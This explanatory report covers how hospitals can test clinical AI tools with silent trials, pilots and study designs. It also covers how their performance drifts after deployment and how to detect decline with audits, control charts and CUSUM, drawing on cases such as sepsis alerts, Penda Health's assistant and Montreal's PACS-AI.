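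Because the team had used the trial's data to find the fix, they needed new patients to test it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 children, in which the model's AUROC was 0.92. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 99%, but only 28 of the children had an obstruction, so that figure is less certain than it looks. Specificity was 52%, so the model still flagged about half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

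### Running a silent trial

A hospital could test the sepsis alert in six steps.

1. **Fix the version, threshold and alert rule.** If the vendor changes any of them halfway through, the results describe two different tools.
2. **Connect the tool to live data and hide the output.** At the University of California, San Francisco, Hawkins, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*, kept results in a separate database, outside the clinical record. Their system selected images partly by written labels such as "PELVIS," so an X-ray with an unexpected label might never reach the model.
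3. **Log every run, and every run that should have happened but didn't.** The log needs the inputs, the output, the tool's version and the time of each. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, a proposal that nobody has yet deployed, would also record which safety checks fired and how often the tool disagreed with clinicians.
4. **Run the tool again on the completed records.** If a patient scored 22 live and 41 once all the results were in, the live data were late or incomplete. This comparison needs no diagnoses, so it can begin in the first week.
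5. **Label the outcomes.** Whoever decides which patients had sepsis shouldn't see the tool's scores. Hawkins's team asked radiologists to enter their own reading of a hip X-ray on a page that already displayed the model's answer, which may have influenced some of them.
6. **Compare the results with criteria set in advance.** The hospital might require a usable score for 98% of eligible patients, a delay of no more than five minutes after each new result, a minimum sensitivity, and no more alerts per shift than the old records predicted.

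A broken data feed usually shows up within days, but accuracy takes much longer to measure. A hospital with 300 septic patients a year would take about ten months to collect the 246 cases needed to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points. It can reasonably end the trial sooner if its study of old records was large and the live scores closely match those on completed records. Even a short trial should include nights and weekends, when staff may record data differently.

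One advantage of silent trials over most later studies is that clinicians don't see the tool's output, so it can't affect the treatment or diagnosis that researchers later use to judge the tool. In Wong and colleagues' study, by contrast, the sepsis alerts were live and could have influenced both.

There is little agreement on how to run these trials, or even on what to call them. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "silent evaluation," "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternative names, and describe the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and found only 18 that were eligible. In two of them, the Toronto kidney study and a study of a blood culture model,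 researchers ran the model on live patients and hid its output. Both teams measured accuracy and changes in the patients, and the Toronto team also timed the software and surveyed families. El Arab and colleagues also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found widely varying terms and reporting and no formal guidance.

A silent trial can't measure what clinicians do with a tool's output, because the output is hidden from them. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can suggest that a tool would save pathologists time but can't establish it.

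### When an alarming output should not stay hidden

Hiding the output is easy to justify while nobody knows whether it is any good, but harder when a patient suffers harm that it might have prevented.

In 2025, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians an assistant called AI Consult, which uses a large language model to check their notes and decisions. For the other half, the tool ran silently, with its alerts logged but hidden from the clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the silent group. The tool had logged several red alerts, the most serious kind, which recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in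 care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

The case looks clearer now than it would have at the time. In the silent group, 45% to 50% of visits began with a red alert, so a red alert alone did little to distinguish this patient from others. Revealing every red alert would have meant turning on an unproven tool for everyone.

The case for revealing an output during a silent trial is much stronger when the output points to something specific, dangerous and treatable that a person can quickly check. If a silent X-ray tool flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist hasn't reported, a second radiologist can look at the image and call the ward. The protocol should specify in advance which findings qualify, who will check them and how fast. If nobody will read the outputs until weeks later, the ethics committee should know that before it approves the trial. It also becomes hard to defend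 hiding a tool's outputs once the tool has met its criteria.

### PACS-AI in Montreal

PACS-AI is free software that lets a hospital run imaging models on its own computers, first without showing doctors the results, and then with the results in the viewer they already use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six hospitals, though four of them mainly use it to analyse old images.

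The software typically checks the hospital's image archive every minute, picks out suitable studies and sends them to the right models. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models analyse angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Over about six weeks in mid-2026, the software created 607 jobs from 413 studies, and 92 of the jobs (15%) failed, all because the study didn't contain the kind of video the model needed. Not running the model was correct in these cases, but a researcher who tested only hand-picked angiograms would not have learned how often they occur.

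The team also found that a model's results could change with the version of PyTorch, a common software library, because some versions process images differently. They now package each model with its software and ten test exams, and check that each hospital's installation reproduces the expected answers. An audit of the other models in the collection found missing files and one model labelled with the wrong type of image. None of those models' results have been displayed in clinical use.

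One of the Montreal models, CathEF, went through the full sequence from silent testing to monitored clinical use. It estimates how well the heart pumps. Doctors usually learn this from an ultrasound, which may not be available during the procedure. In 207 patients at two hospitals, CathEF identified severely reduced pumping with an AUROC of 0.90. It did worse when the comparison ultrasound was done more than two days later, perhaps partly because the patient's heart had changed by then.

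Clinicians can rate each result in the viewer. Over 13 weeks, 78% of 638 ratings were positive. But the ratings covered only 15% of the reports, and clinicians were more likely to review results that were flagged or that they disagreed with, so 78% isn't an estimate of accuracy. The reasons for the 140 negative ratings are more useful. Clinicians said that the model had missed a relevant finding in 41 cases and had used the wrong images or the wrong side of the body in 19. Kadoury and colleagues haven't yet measured whether patients do better.

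### Testing the person and the tool together

After a successful silent trial, a hospital can let one ward act on the alerts. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends first checking that users understand the system, then running a pilot in which a person approves every action and a tested fallback is ready. For the sepsis alert, the obvious fallback is the ward's existing sepsis screening.

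The pilot is necessary because even a very accurate tool may not make its users more accurate. Suppose a doctor makes the right yes-or-no decision in 80% of cases and a tool in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the tool is right in 18, only the doctor is right in eight, and both are wrong in two. The doctor's accuracy with the tool depends on which answer the doctor chooses in the 26 cases where the two disagree.

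| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never follows the tool | 80 |
| Follows it a third of the time, at random | 83 |
| Always follows it | 90 |
| Follows it 90% of the time when it is right and 10% when it is wrong | 95 |

A doctor who always follows the tool does better than before but gets eight cases wrong that they would have got right alone. To reach 95, the doctor has to be good at telling when the tool is wrong.

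In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested feedback from a language model at two Nigerian clinics without putting patients at risk. Community health workers wrote a care plan, received the model's feedback and could then revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

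The model made almost four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, yet the physicians saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for three common conditions also showed no significant increase in cases found. But other doctors who read only the written notes rated the assisted plans higher, so a hospital that judged the tool by its effect on notes would probably have bought it.

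Ignoring good advice is just as much of a problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of Penda's assistant in which experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. The experts considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified.

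The effect can also depend on who uses the tool. With help from DeepRV, another of the Montreal models, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72% to 78% and medical students' from 44% to 64%. A hospital should therefore run its pilot with the staff who will use the tool every day. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for such evaluations, suggests deciding beforehand which problems, such as over-reliance, are likely in a given workplace, and measuring those. The hospital should also measure workload, because nurses who spend time on false alarms have less time for other patients.

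### Choosing a study design

To find out whether a tool helps, a hospital has to compare care with and without it.

| Design | Comparison | Main weakness at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same wards before and after the start date | Anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool |
| Stepped-wedge | Wards that start on different dates, in random order | One hospital has few wards, and staff move between them |
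| Randomised by clinician | Clinicians with the tool and colleagues without it | Colleagues share what they learn, which hides part of the effect |
| Randomised by patient | Alerts on for some patients and silent for others | The same staff treat both groups and may change how they treat everyone |

A before-and-after study is the cheapest design but also the easiest to misread. A stepped-wedge design, in which wards start using the tool at different times, is better because researchers can compare wards that have started with wards that haven't in the same month, and every ward eventually gets the tool. Randomising patients gives the fairest comparison, if the software can hide alerts for half of them.

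Whatever the design, one hospital usually has too few patients to detect an effect on deaths. If 15% of septic patients die and the alert would reduce this to 12%, even a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with 300 septic patients a year would need more than 13 years to enrol that many. Time to antibiotics is a more realistic measure. With a standard deviation of three hours, about 280 patients would be enough to detect a one-hour improvement. Faster treatment doesn't prove that fewer people die, but if treatment is no faster, the alert is unlikely to be saving many lives.

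*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), by Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, used a before-and-after design to evaluate COMPOSER, an alert for nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. It compared 705 days before the alert with 145 days after it, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) than a statistical model predicted it would have been without the alert, a relative fall of 17%. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments 5 percentage points more often, which makes a real effect more plausible. But the earlier period began in January 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The results are encouraging for this alert in these departments but are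 weak evidence for a different product elsewhere.

Most tools have no evidence of this kind. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 published trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found that 81% reported a positive main result. Developers probably run trials on their most promising tools, and disappointing trials may go unpublished, so a buyer shouldn't expect the same success rate from an untested product.

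### Penda Health's two rollouts

Penda's assistant runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician makes the final decision.

Korom and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to have the assistant or not, then compared the 57 who had it with the 49 who didn't. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits from January to April 2025. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in.

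For the first month, Penda trained the clinicians and otherwise let them use the assistant as they liked. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the silent group, where nobody could see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the assistant was often too slow. It had been fast enough in testing but slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late.

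Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average, and adjusted the alerts so that they no longer called for tests the clinics didn't have. From March, it also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

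| Reduction in errors compared with the silent group | First month | Active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the later improvement to the active rollout. That is plausible, but the software had also improved, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. A hospital that copied the software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

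The assistant also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

Whether patients benefited is less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the assistant group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the silent group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer. The physicians rated only the notes, which were longer in the assistant group, and the Nigerian study suggests that better notes don't always mean better care. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters.

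Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial in the same network to measure patient outcomes, with 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients. Experts judged whether treatment had failed, and the researchers lost track of only about 1% of patients. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans again got higher ratings with the assistant, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

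The trial may have underestimated what the assistant can do. Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts this time, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so any control clinicians who had used the assistant in that study may have kept some of what they learned. The model, GPT-4o, is now well behind the best available, although a better model wouldn't help clinicians who ignore its alerts. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, so several clinic networks would probably have to run such a trial together.

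## Why does performance change after deployment?

A tool's performance can change even if nobody touches its software, because the patients, staff routines and data around it keep changing. Some changes break a tool within a day, so the hospital has to find the cause quickly and perhaps switch the tool off in the meantime. Others make it slightly less accurate each year, which calls for planned checks and an occasional adjustment. The causes include changes in the people served, the practice around the tool, equipment and record systems, definitions and codes, the tool's own version, and its users' habits.

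### Patients and medical practice

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted Epic Sepsis Model alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain part of this increase, because they left the hospitals with fewer healthy patients, but they can't explain why the number of alerts rose by 410 a day.

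The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said they were getting too many. The researchers didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, and many of the extra ones may have correctly identified very sick people. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to alerts around treating bacterial sepsis, so a correct alert about a COVID-19 patient could still prompt the wrong treatment.

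The best-known case of slow change comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for military veterans. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues used 2003 admissions to build models that predict kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROC stayed near 0.75 while the models increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction was right in 2003 and stayed the same would have predicted about a quarter too many cases by 2012.

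Changes in medical practice can also move predictions and outcomes in opposite directions, as happened with EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model. Van Calster and colleagues cite one explanation, that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on patients the model rated as riskier, while also helping those patients survive. A useful tool can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes by prompting treatment that prevents the outcome it predicted.

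### Equipment, records and codes

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that a commercial breast-screening AI tool would have recalled about three times as many women after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, even though the AI itself hadn't changed. The tool needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, it would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found.

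Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, say that the change in the images was hardly visible to the human eye, so radiologists could easily have missed it. Their audit of 498 UK machines found between two and seven software versions in use for each model of machine. In one physics department's records, some versions lasted ten years and others only one or two. A screening centre could therefore have stable results for years until an upgrade changes them in a day, and it can't always reverse the upgrade. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025), a study of breast ultrasound, found that some AI models still worked well after an update and others worked poorly.

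New equipment can also make an AI tool fail suddenly, and if a hospital adds the machines one by one, these failures can look like a slow decline in the overall figures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging tools that the Mayo Clinic built for its own use. One of them outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans. It often failed on scans from a new type of CT machine, because the images were too large or the slices too thin. The staff who reported the failures saw each one as unique, and the team found the pattern only at the tool's annual review. Meanwhile, specialists had to draw the outlines by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.

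Changes to names and codes can stop a tool from running. Another Mayo tool, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, selected images by scan name. When someone changed the name, the tool's weekly runs fell to zero. Wrong codes can also leave a tool running but make its output wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the codes for how a patient takes a medicine, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some produced false alarms, and others stopped alerts that should have appeared. These alerts were rule-based, but an AI model that uses the same codes could go wrong in the same way.

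### New versions and users' habits

A new version of an AI system can be better on average and still worse for some patients. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial breast-screening tool, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Among the 737 cancers that screening had found, the newer version gave 689 the highest risk score, compared with 642 for the older one. But 11 cancers that had received the highest score from the older version received a lower one from the newer version, and in three of these both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious.

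The update would also affect workload. Radiologists had recalled 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer. The older version gave 774 of them the highest score and the newer version 963, so a centre that recalled every woman with the highest score would have recalled more of these women after updating. A hospital usually knows when it installs a new version, but the vendor of a hosted language model may change the model without the hospital installing anything.

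There is much less evidence on users' habits. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023. The figure covers one year, so we can't tell whether staff had gradually stopped responding or had never responded much. In a clearer but less serious case at the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues noticed an unusual peak in reviews of one tool's results. A new user had been reviewing them by mistake while looking for another tool's. In both cases the model could be as accurate as ever, so testing accuracy alone would miss the problem.

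### How large and how fast are the changes?

Recent studies disagree considerably about speed. They also measured different things, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| What the researchers followed | AUROC | Calibration or PPV |
|---|---|---|
| VA risk score, 2016 to 2020 | Stable | PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3% |
| Six models at two German hospitals, up to 2021 | No significant change | Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not kidney injury |
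| Tooth-loss model, 2016 to 2024 | 0.864 to 0.850 | Actual cases fell from 101% to 79% of those predicted |
| Intensive care models in Hong Kong, one to ten years old | 0.85 to 0.88 | Not measured |
| Four tools at one organisation, 18 to 24 months | Fell by 0.02 to 0.07 | Calibration worsened for all four |

The largest of these studies, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), tracked a VA score that estimates the chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans a year. It found no significant change in performance between 2016 and 2018, but by 2020 the positive predictive value among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores had fallen by 4 percentage points.

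Most of this fall in PPV came from a drop in the share of veterans who were admitted or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. That drop alone would have lowered the PPV to about 15%, even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 values. Removing the inputs that had changed most, such as clinic visits and telehealth use, didn't reduce the decline. Recalibration wouldn't have helped either, because it leaves the same people in the top tenth. The VA would have had to flag fewer people or accept more false alarms.

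Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the pandemic, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The largest drop in PPV, from about 18% to 16%, was for scores from December 2019. The 90-day follow-up for those scores was nearly over when US lockdowns began in mid-March 2020, so something else probably contributed, possibly a change in how the VA recorded admissions.

The German results are the best evidence of stability. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury that the researchers trained at each hospital and tested on data from later years. They found no surge in alerts during the pandemic and no significant loss of net benefit at the thresholds they considered relevant. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, which the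 hospitals identified from discharge codes, but not for kidney injury, which had clinical criteria. Changes in coding may partly explain this, although kidney injury was also far more common, which makes its calibration easier to measure. The team was testing its own models, and some of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company.

Two other studies also found that models' ability to rank people by risk changed slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), the Hong Kong study, a model trained on 2008 data still had an AUROC of 0.85 in 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. The tooth-loss model in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) ranked people almost as well after eight years but predicted about a quarter too many cases, a pattern similar to that of the VA kidney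 models.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found a much faster decline in four tools that were in daily use and were never retrained or adjusted. Within six months, AUROC had fallen by only 0.01 to 0.03, but all four calibration slopes had dropped. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the tool's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. The slopes started at about 1, averaged 0.86 to 0.95 in the first six months and 0.69 to 0.89 after that. The radiology tool had the smallest calibration problem but the largest overall fall in AUROC, from 0.86 to 0.79.

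Calibration worsened as more inputs, including recent vital signs and laboratory results, went missing or arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had little association with this decline. The study doesn't prove that missing or late data caused the decline, and it covers a single organisation. Some of the decline may also come from comparing validation data with live data, though performance kept falling after the first six months.

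Still, missing data may explain why the other studies found slower change. The VA, German and Hong Kong researchers all ran models on stored records, which can hide delays in the data. A similar gap appeared in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), where Google's mammography tool did well on 115,973 stored examinations but needed a new threshold when researchers ran it live at 12 British sites. Studies of stored records are therefore good evidence about changes in patients, but they probably underestimate how often a live tool goes wrong.

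### Do 91% of models degrade?

The often-quoted claim that 91% of AI models get worse over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four common types of model on 32 datasets. None of the datasets involved diagnosis or treatment. Fifteen concerned flight delays at US airports, 11 share prices, four waiting times at outpatient clinics and two the weather in Basel.

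For each of the 128 combinations, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date and divided its error on that date by its error at the start. They report "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the combinations, but don't state in the main text how large an increase in error counted as degradation.

This is useful evidence that models can get worse over time even when their data show no abrupt change. But the 91% figure doesn't measure how often high-stakes tools degrade, because the datasets aren't a sample of such tools. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and each dataset counts four times. Share prices can also rise well beyond their range in the single year of training data, which is a particular problem for models built from decision trees. *High Time for Pathology AI* repeats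 the 91% figure but rightly warns that it doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year while a simple regression stayed accurate. But *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven methods on VA data and found that neural networks and random forests kept their calibration better than most of the regressions. A hospital therefore can't predict from the type of model alone how long a tool will perform well.

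### How often to look

None of these studies compared monitoring schedules, so the intervals below are inferred from how quickly problems appeared and how long it takes to collect enough cases to detect them.

| Cause | How quickly it can appear | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs or changed codes | Same day | Automatic checks every day, and a count of runs every week |
| Upgrade to equipment or records | Same day | Before the upgrade if possible, and on the first cases after it |
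| New version of the tool | Same day | Before switching |
| Sudden change in patients | One to three weeks | Weekly number of alerts and share of patients with one |
| Slow change in patients or practice | Months to years | Calibration and accuracy once or twice a year, or more often at large sites |
| Users' habits | Unknown | Monthly share of alerts that staff act on |

Checking performance more often doesn't always help. A hospital with 300 septic patients a year gets about 25 new cases a month. With so few cases, a sensitivity of 80% can be measured only to within 16 percentage points, so most changes between monthly reviews would be due to chance. Half a year of cases narrows the margin to about 6 points. Counting alerts or missing laboratory results is much quicker because it doesn't require knowing who had sepsis. In the 24 US hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from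 9% to 11% in the first week after the first COVID-19 case and to 15% in the second week, so a weekly count would have shown the change early.

A fixed schedule also isn't enough on its own. Davis and colleagues recommend updating in response to periods of rapid drift rather than only once or twice a year. The hospital doesn't have to wait for the figures to change after an upgrade if the people who maintain its scanners, laboratory systems and code lists tell the team responsible for the AI in advance.

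## How can a decline in performance be detected?

A hospital can notice a broken data feed within a day, but it may need months to notice that a tool is missing more patients than before. The quickest signals show only that something has changed. To check whether the tool is still accurate, staff need diagnoses or outcomes, which arrive late and may have been affected by the tool's use. Most hospitals will therefore need to monitor several signals and decide in advance how large a change in each should raise an alarm.

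### What to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| System faults, such as failed runs | Broken feeds, renamed codes | Wrong answers that arrive on time | Minutes to a week |
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or scanner models | New patients, new equipment | A change in what the inputs mean | Days to weeks |
| Outputs, such as alerts per day | Sudden surges or silences | Whether the alerts are right | Days to weeks |
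| Users' responses, such as overrides | Ignored alerts, errors that users notice | Errors that users don't notice | Weeks to months |
| Audited samples | False alarms, and misses if auditors include unflagged cases | Rare errors | Weeks to months |
| Confirmed outcomes | Changes in accuracy and calibration | Outcomes that the tool prevented | Weeks to years |

System faults are the easiest problems to detect automatically. At the Mayo Clinic, IT staff get an email when an imaging tool crashes or uses too much memory. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to point out missing results themselves, according to Cook and colleagues. The clinic also counts each tool's weekly runs, but a run doesn't mean anyone used the result, because the software processes many scans automatically.

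The clinic monitors inputs with a simple rule that alerts staff when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before. This rule can detect a new type of CT machine on its first scan, but it can't show whether the tool will work on that machine's images.

Counting outputs can miss errors that cancel out. If a sepsis alert starts missing ten septic patients a month and flags ten healthy ones instead, the number of alerts stays the same. A surge in alerts, like the one during the pandemic, is also ambiguous because the patients may really be sicker.

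Users' responses are harder still to interpret. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions over three months in which eight clinicians at two NHS organisations reviewed the output of commercial chest X-ray tools. At one site, the clinicians agreed with the tools about 72% of the time throughout. At the other, agreement rose from about 70% to just over 80%. The clinicians there may have learned when to trust the tools, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The study had no independent reading of the X-rays, so it couldn't show which. Rising agreement is therefore a good reason to audit some cases, but it isn't evidence that the tool has improved.

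Confirmed outcomes are the most informative signal of a decline, but usually the slowest to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of this delay on monitoring a mental health model whose positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor raised an alarm soon after the decline began when it received the true outcomes immediately, but raised none before the simulation ended when they arrived a year late.

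Staff can check for a decline sooner by using a substitute outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the examples of laboratory results, billing codes, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. But a substitute can drift too. If a hospital changes how it codes sepsis, a tool judged against those codes may seem to get worse when only the coding has changed.

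### Auditing a sample

Audits matter most when no clinician routinely checks the tool's output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers AI that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays. The sample has to be fairly large. If radiologists read 300 and find no missed disease, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, or 100 missed patients in 10,000 X-rays.

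Auditors find more errors if they concentrate on doubtful cases, but they have to weight the results. Suppose a tool leaves 10,000 X-rays unflagged, and 1,000 of these scored just below the threshold. Auditors read 200 of the 1,000 and find ten missed cases, which implies about 50 in that group. They read 200 of the other 9,000 and find one, which implies about 45. The estimated miss rate is 95 in 10,000, or just under 1%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 11 in 400, or nearly 3%. The weighted estimate is still rough, since almost half of it depends on a single X-ray.

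An audit can also become misleading when the patients change and the sampling plan doesn't. Suppose auditors check 90 men and ten women every month, to match the hospital's patients, and find errors for seven of the men and two of the women. The overall error rate is 9%. If 90% of the hospital's patients are later women, the same plan will still give 9%, although the true rate will be about 19%. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), from which this example is adapted, recommends monitoring inputs partly for this reason.

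### Control charts

All these measures vary by chance, so staff need a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits around its usual level, often three standard deviations on either side. If a hospital averages 110 alerts a week, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 10.5, so the limits are roughly 79 and 141. Real counts usually vary more than this, for example because of winter infections, so it is better to base the limits on how much the hospital's own weekly counts have varied in the past.

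This kind of chart is good at detecting large, sudden changes but slow to detect modest ones. Suppose a hospital has ten sepsis cases a month and its sepsis alert misses 10% of them, or one a month on average. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the average rises to two, but months with two misses were already common. An alarm set to go off at four or more misses in a month would take about eight months, on average, to detect the change.

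### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects modest changes sooner because it adds up evidence from one case to the next. Hospitals already use it to monitor surgeons. Each time staff confirm a case of sepsis, they update a running total, S:

New S = max(0, old S + w)

The weight w depends on whether the tool found the case. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the standard weights, which compare an acceptable failure rate with the smallest unacceptable one. Here these are miss rates of 10% and 20%:

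- for a missed case, w = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = +0.69;
- for a detected case, w = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.12.

These are log-likelihood ratios. A miss is twice as likely if the miss rate is 20% as it is if the rate is 10%, so a miss counts as strong evidence of decline. A detected case is only slightly less likely at the higher miss rate, so it counts as weak evidence that nothing has changed. The total might develop like this:

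| Case | Result | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.69 |
| 3 | Detected | 0.58 |
| 4 | Detected | 0.46 |
| 5 | Missed | 1.15 |
| 6 | Detected | 1.03 |

About six detected cases cancel one miss. At a miss rate of 10%, there are nine detected cases for every miss, so S keeps falling back to zero. At 20%, there are only four, so S tends to rise.

The first case in the table has a negative weight but leaves S at zero, because S cannot fall below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that this floor lets the chart detect a decline quickly even after a run of good results. Without it, a tool that had worked well for 100 cases would typically have a total of about −3.7, and the total would have to rise by that much more before the chart could raise an alarm.

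Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at 3. When S reaches 3, the results since it was last at zero are about 20 times as likely with a miss rate of 20% as with one of 10%, because e³ is about 20. Once the miss rate has doubled, S rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.044, per true case. Dividing 3 by 0.044 gives very roughly 70 true cases, or seven months at ten a month. The actual average is about 53 cases, because the floor at zero cancels some of the subtractions.

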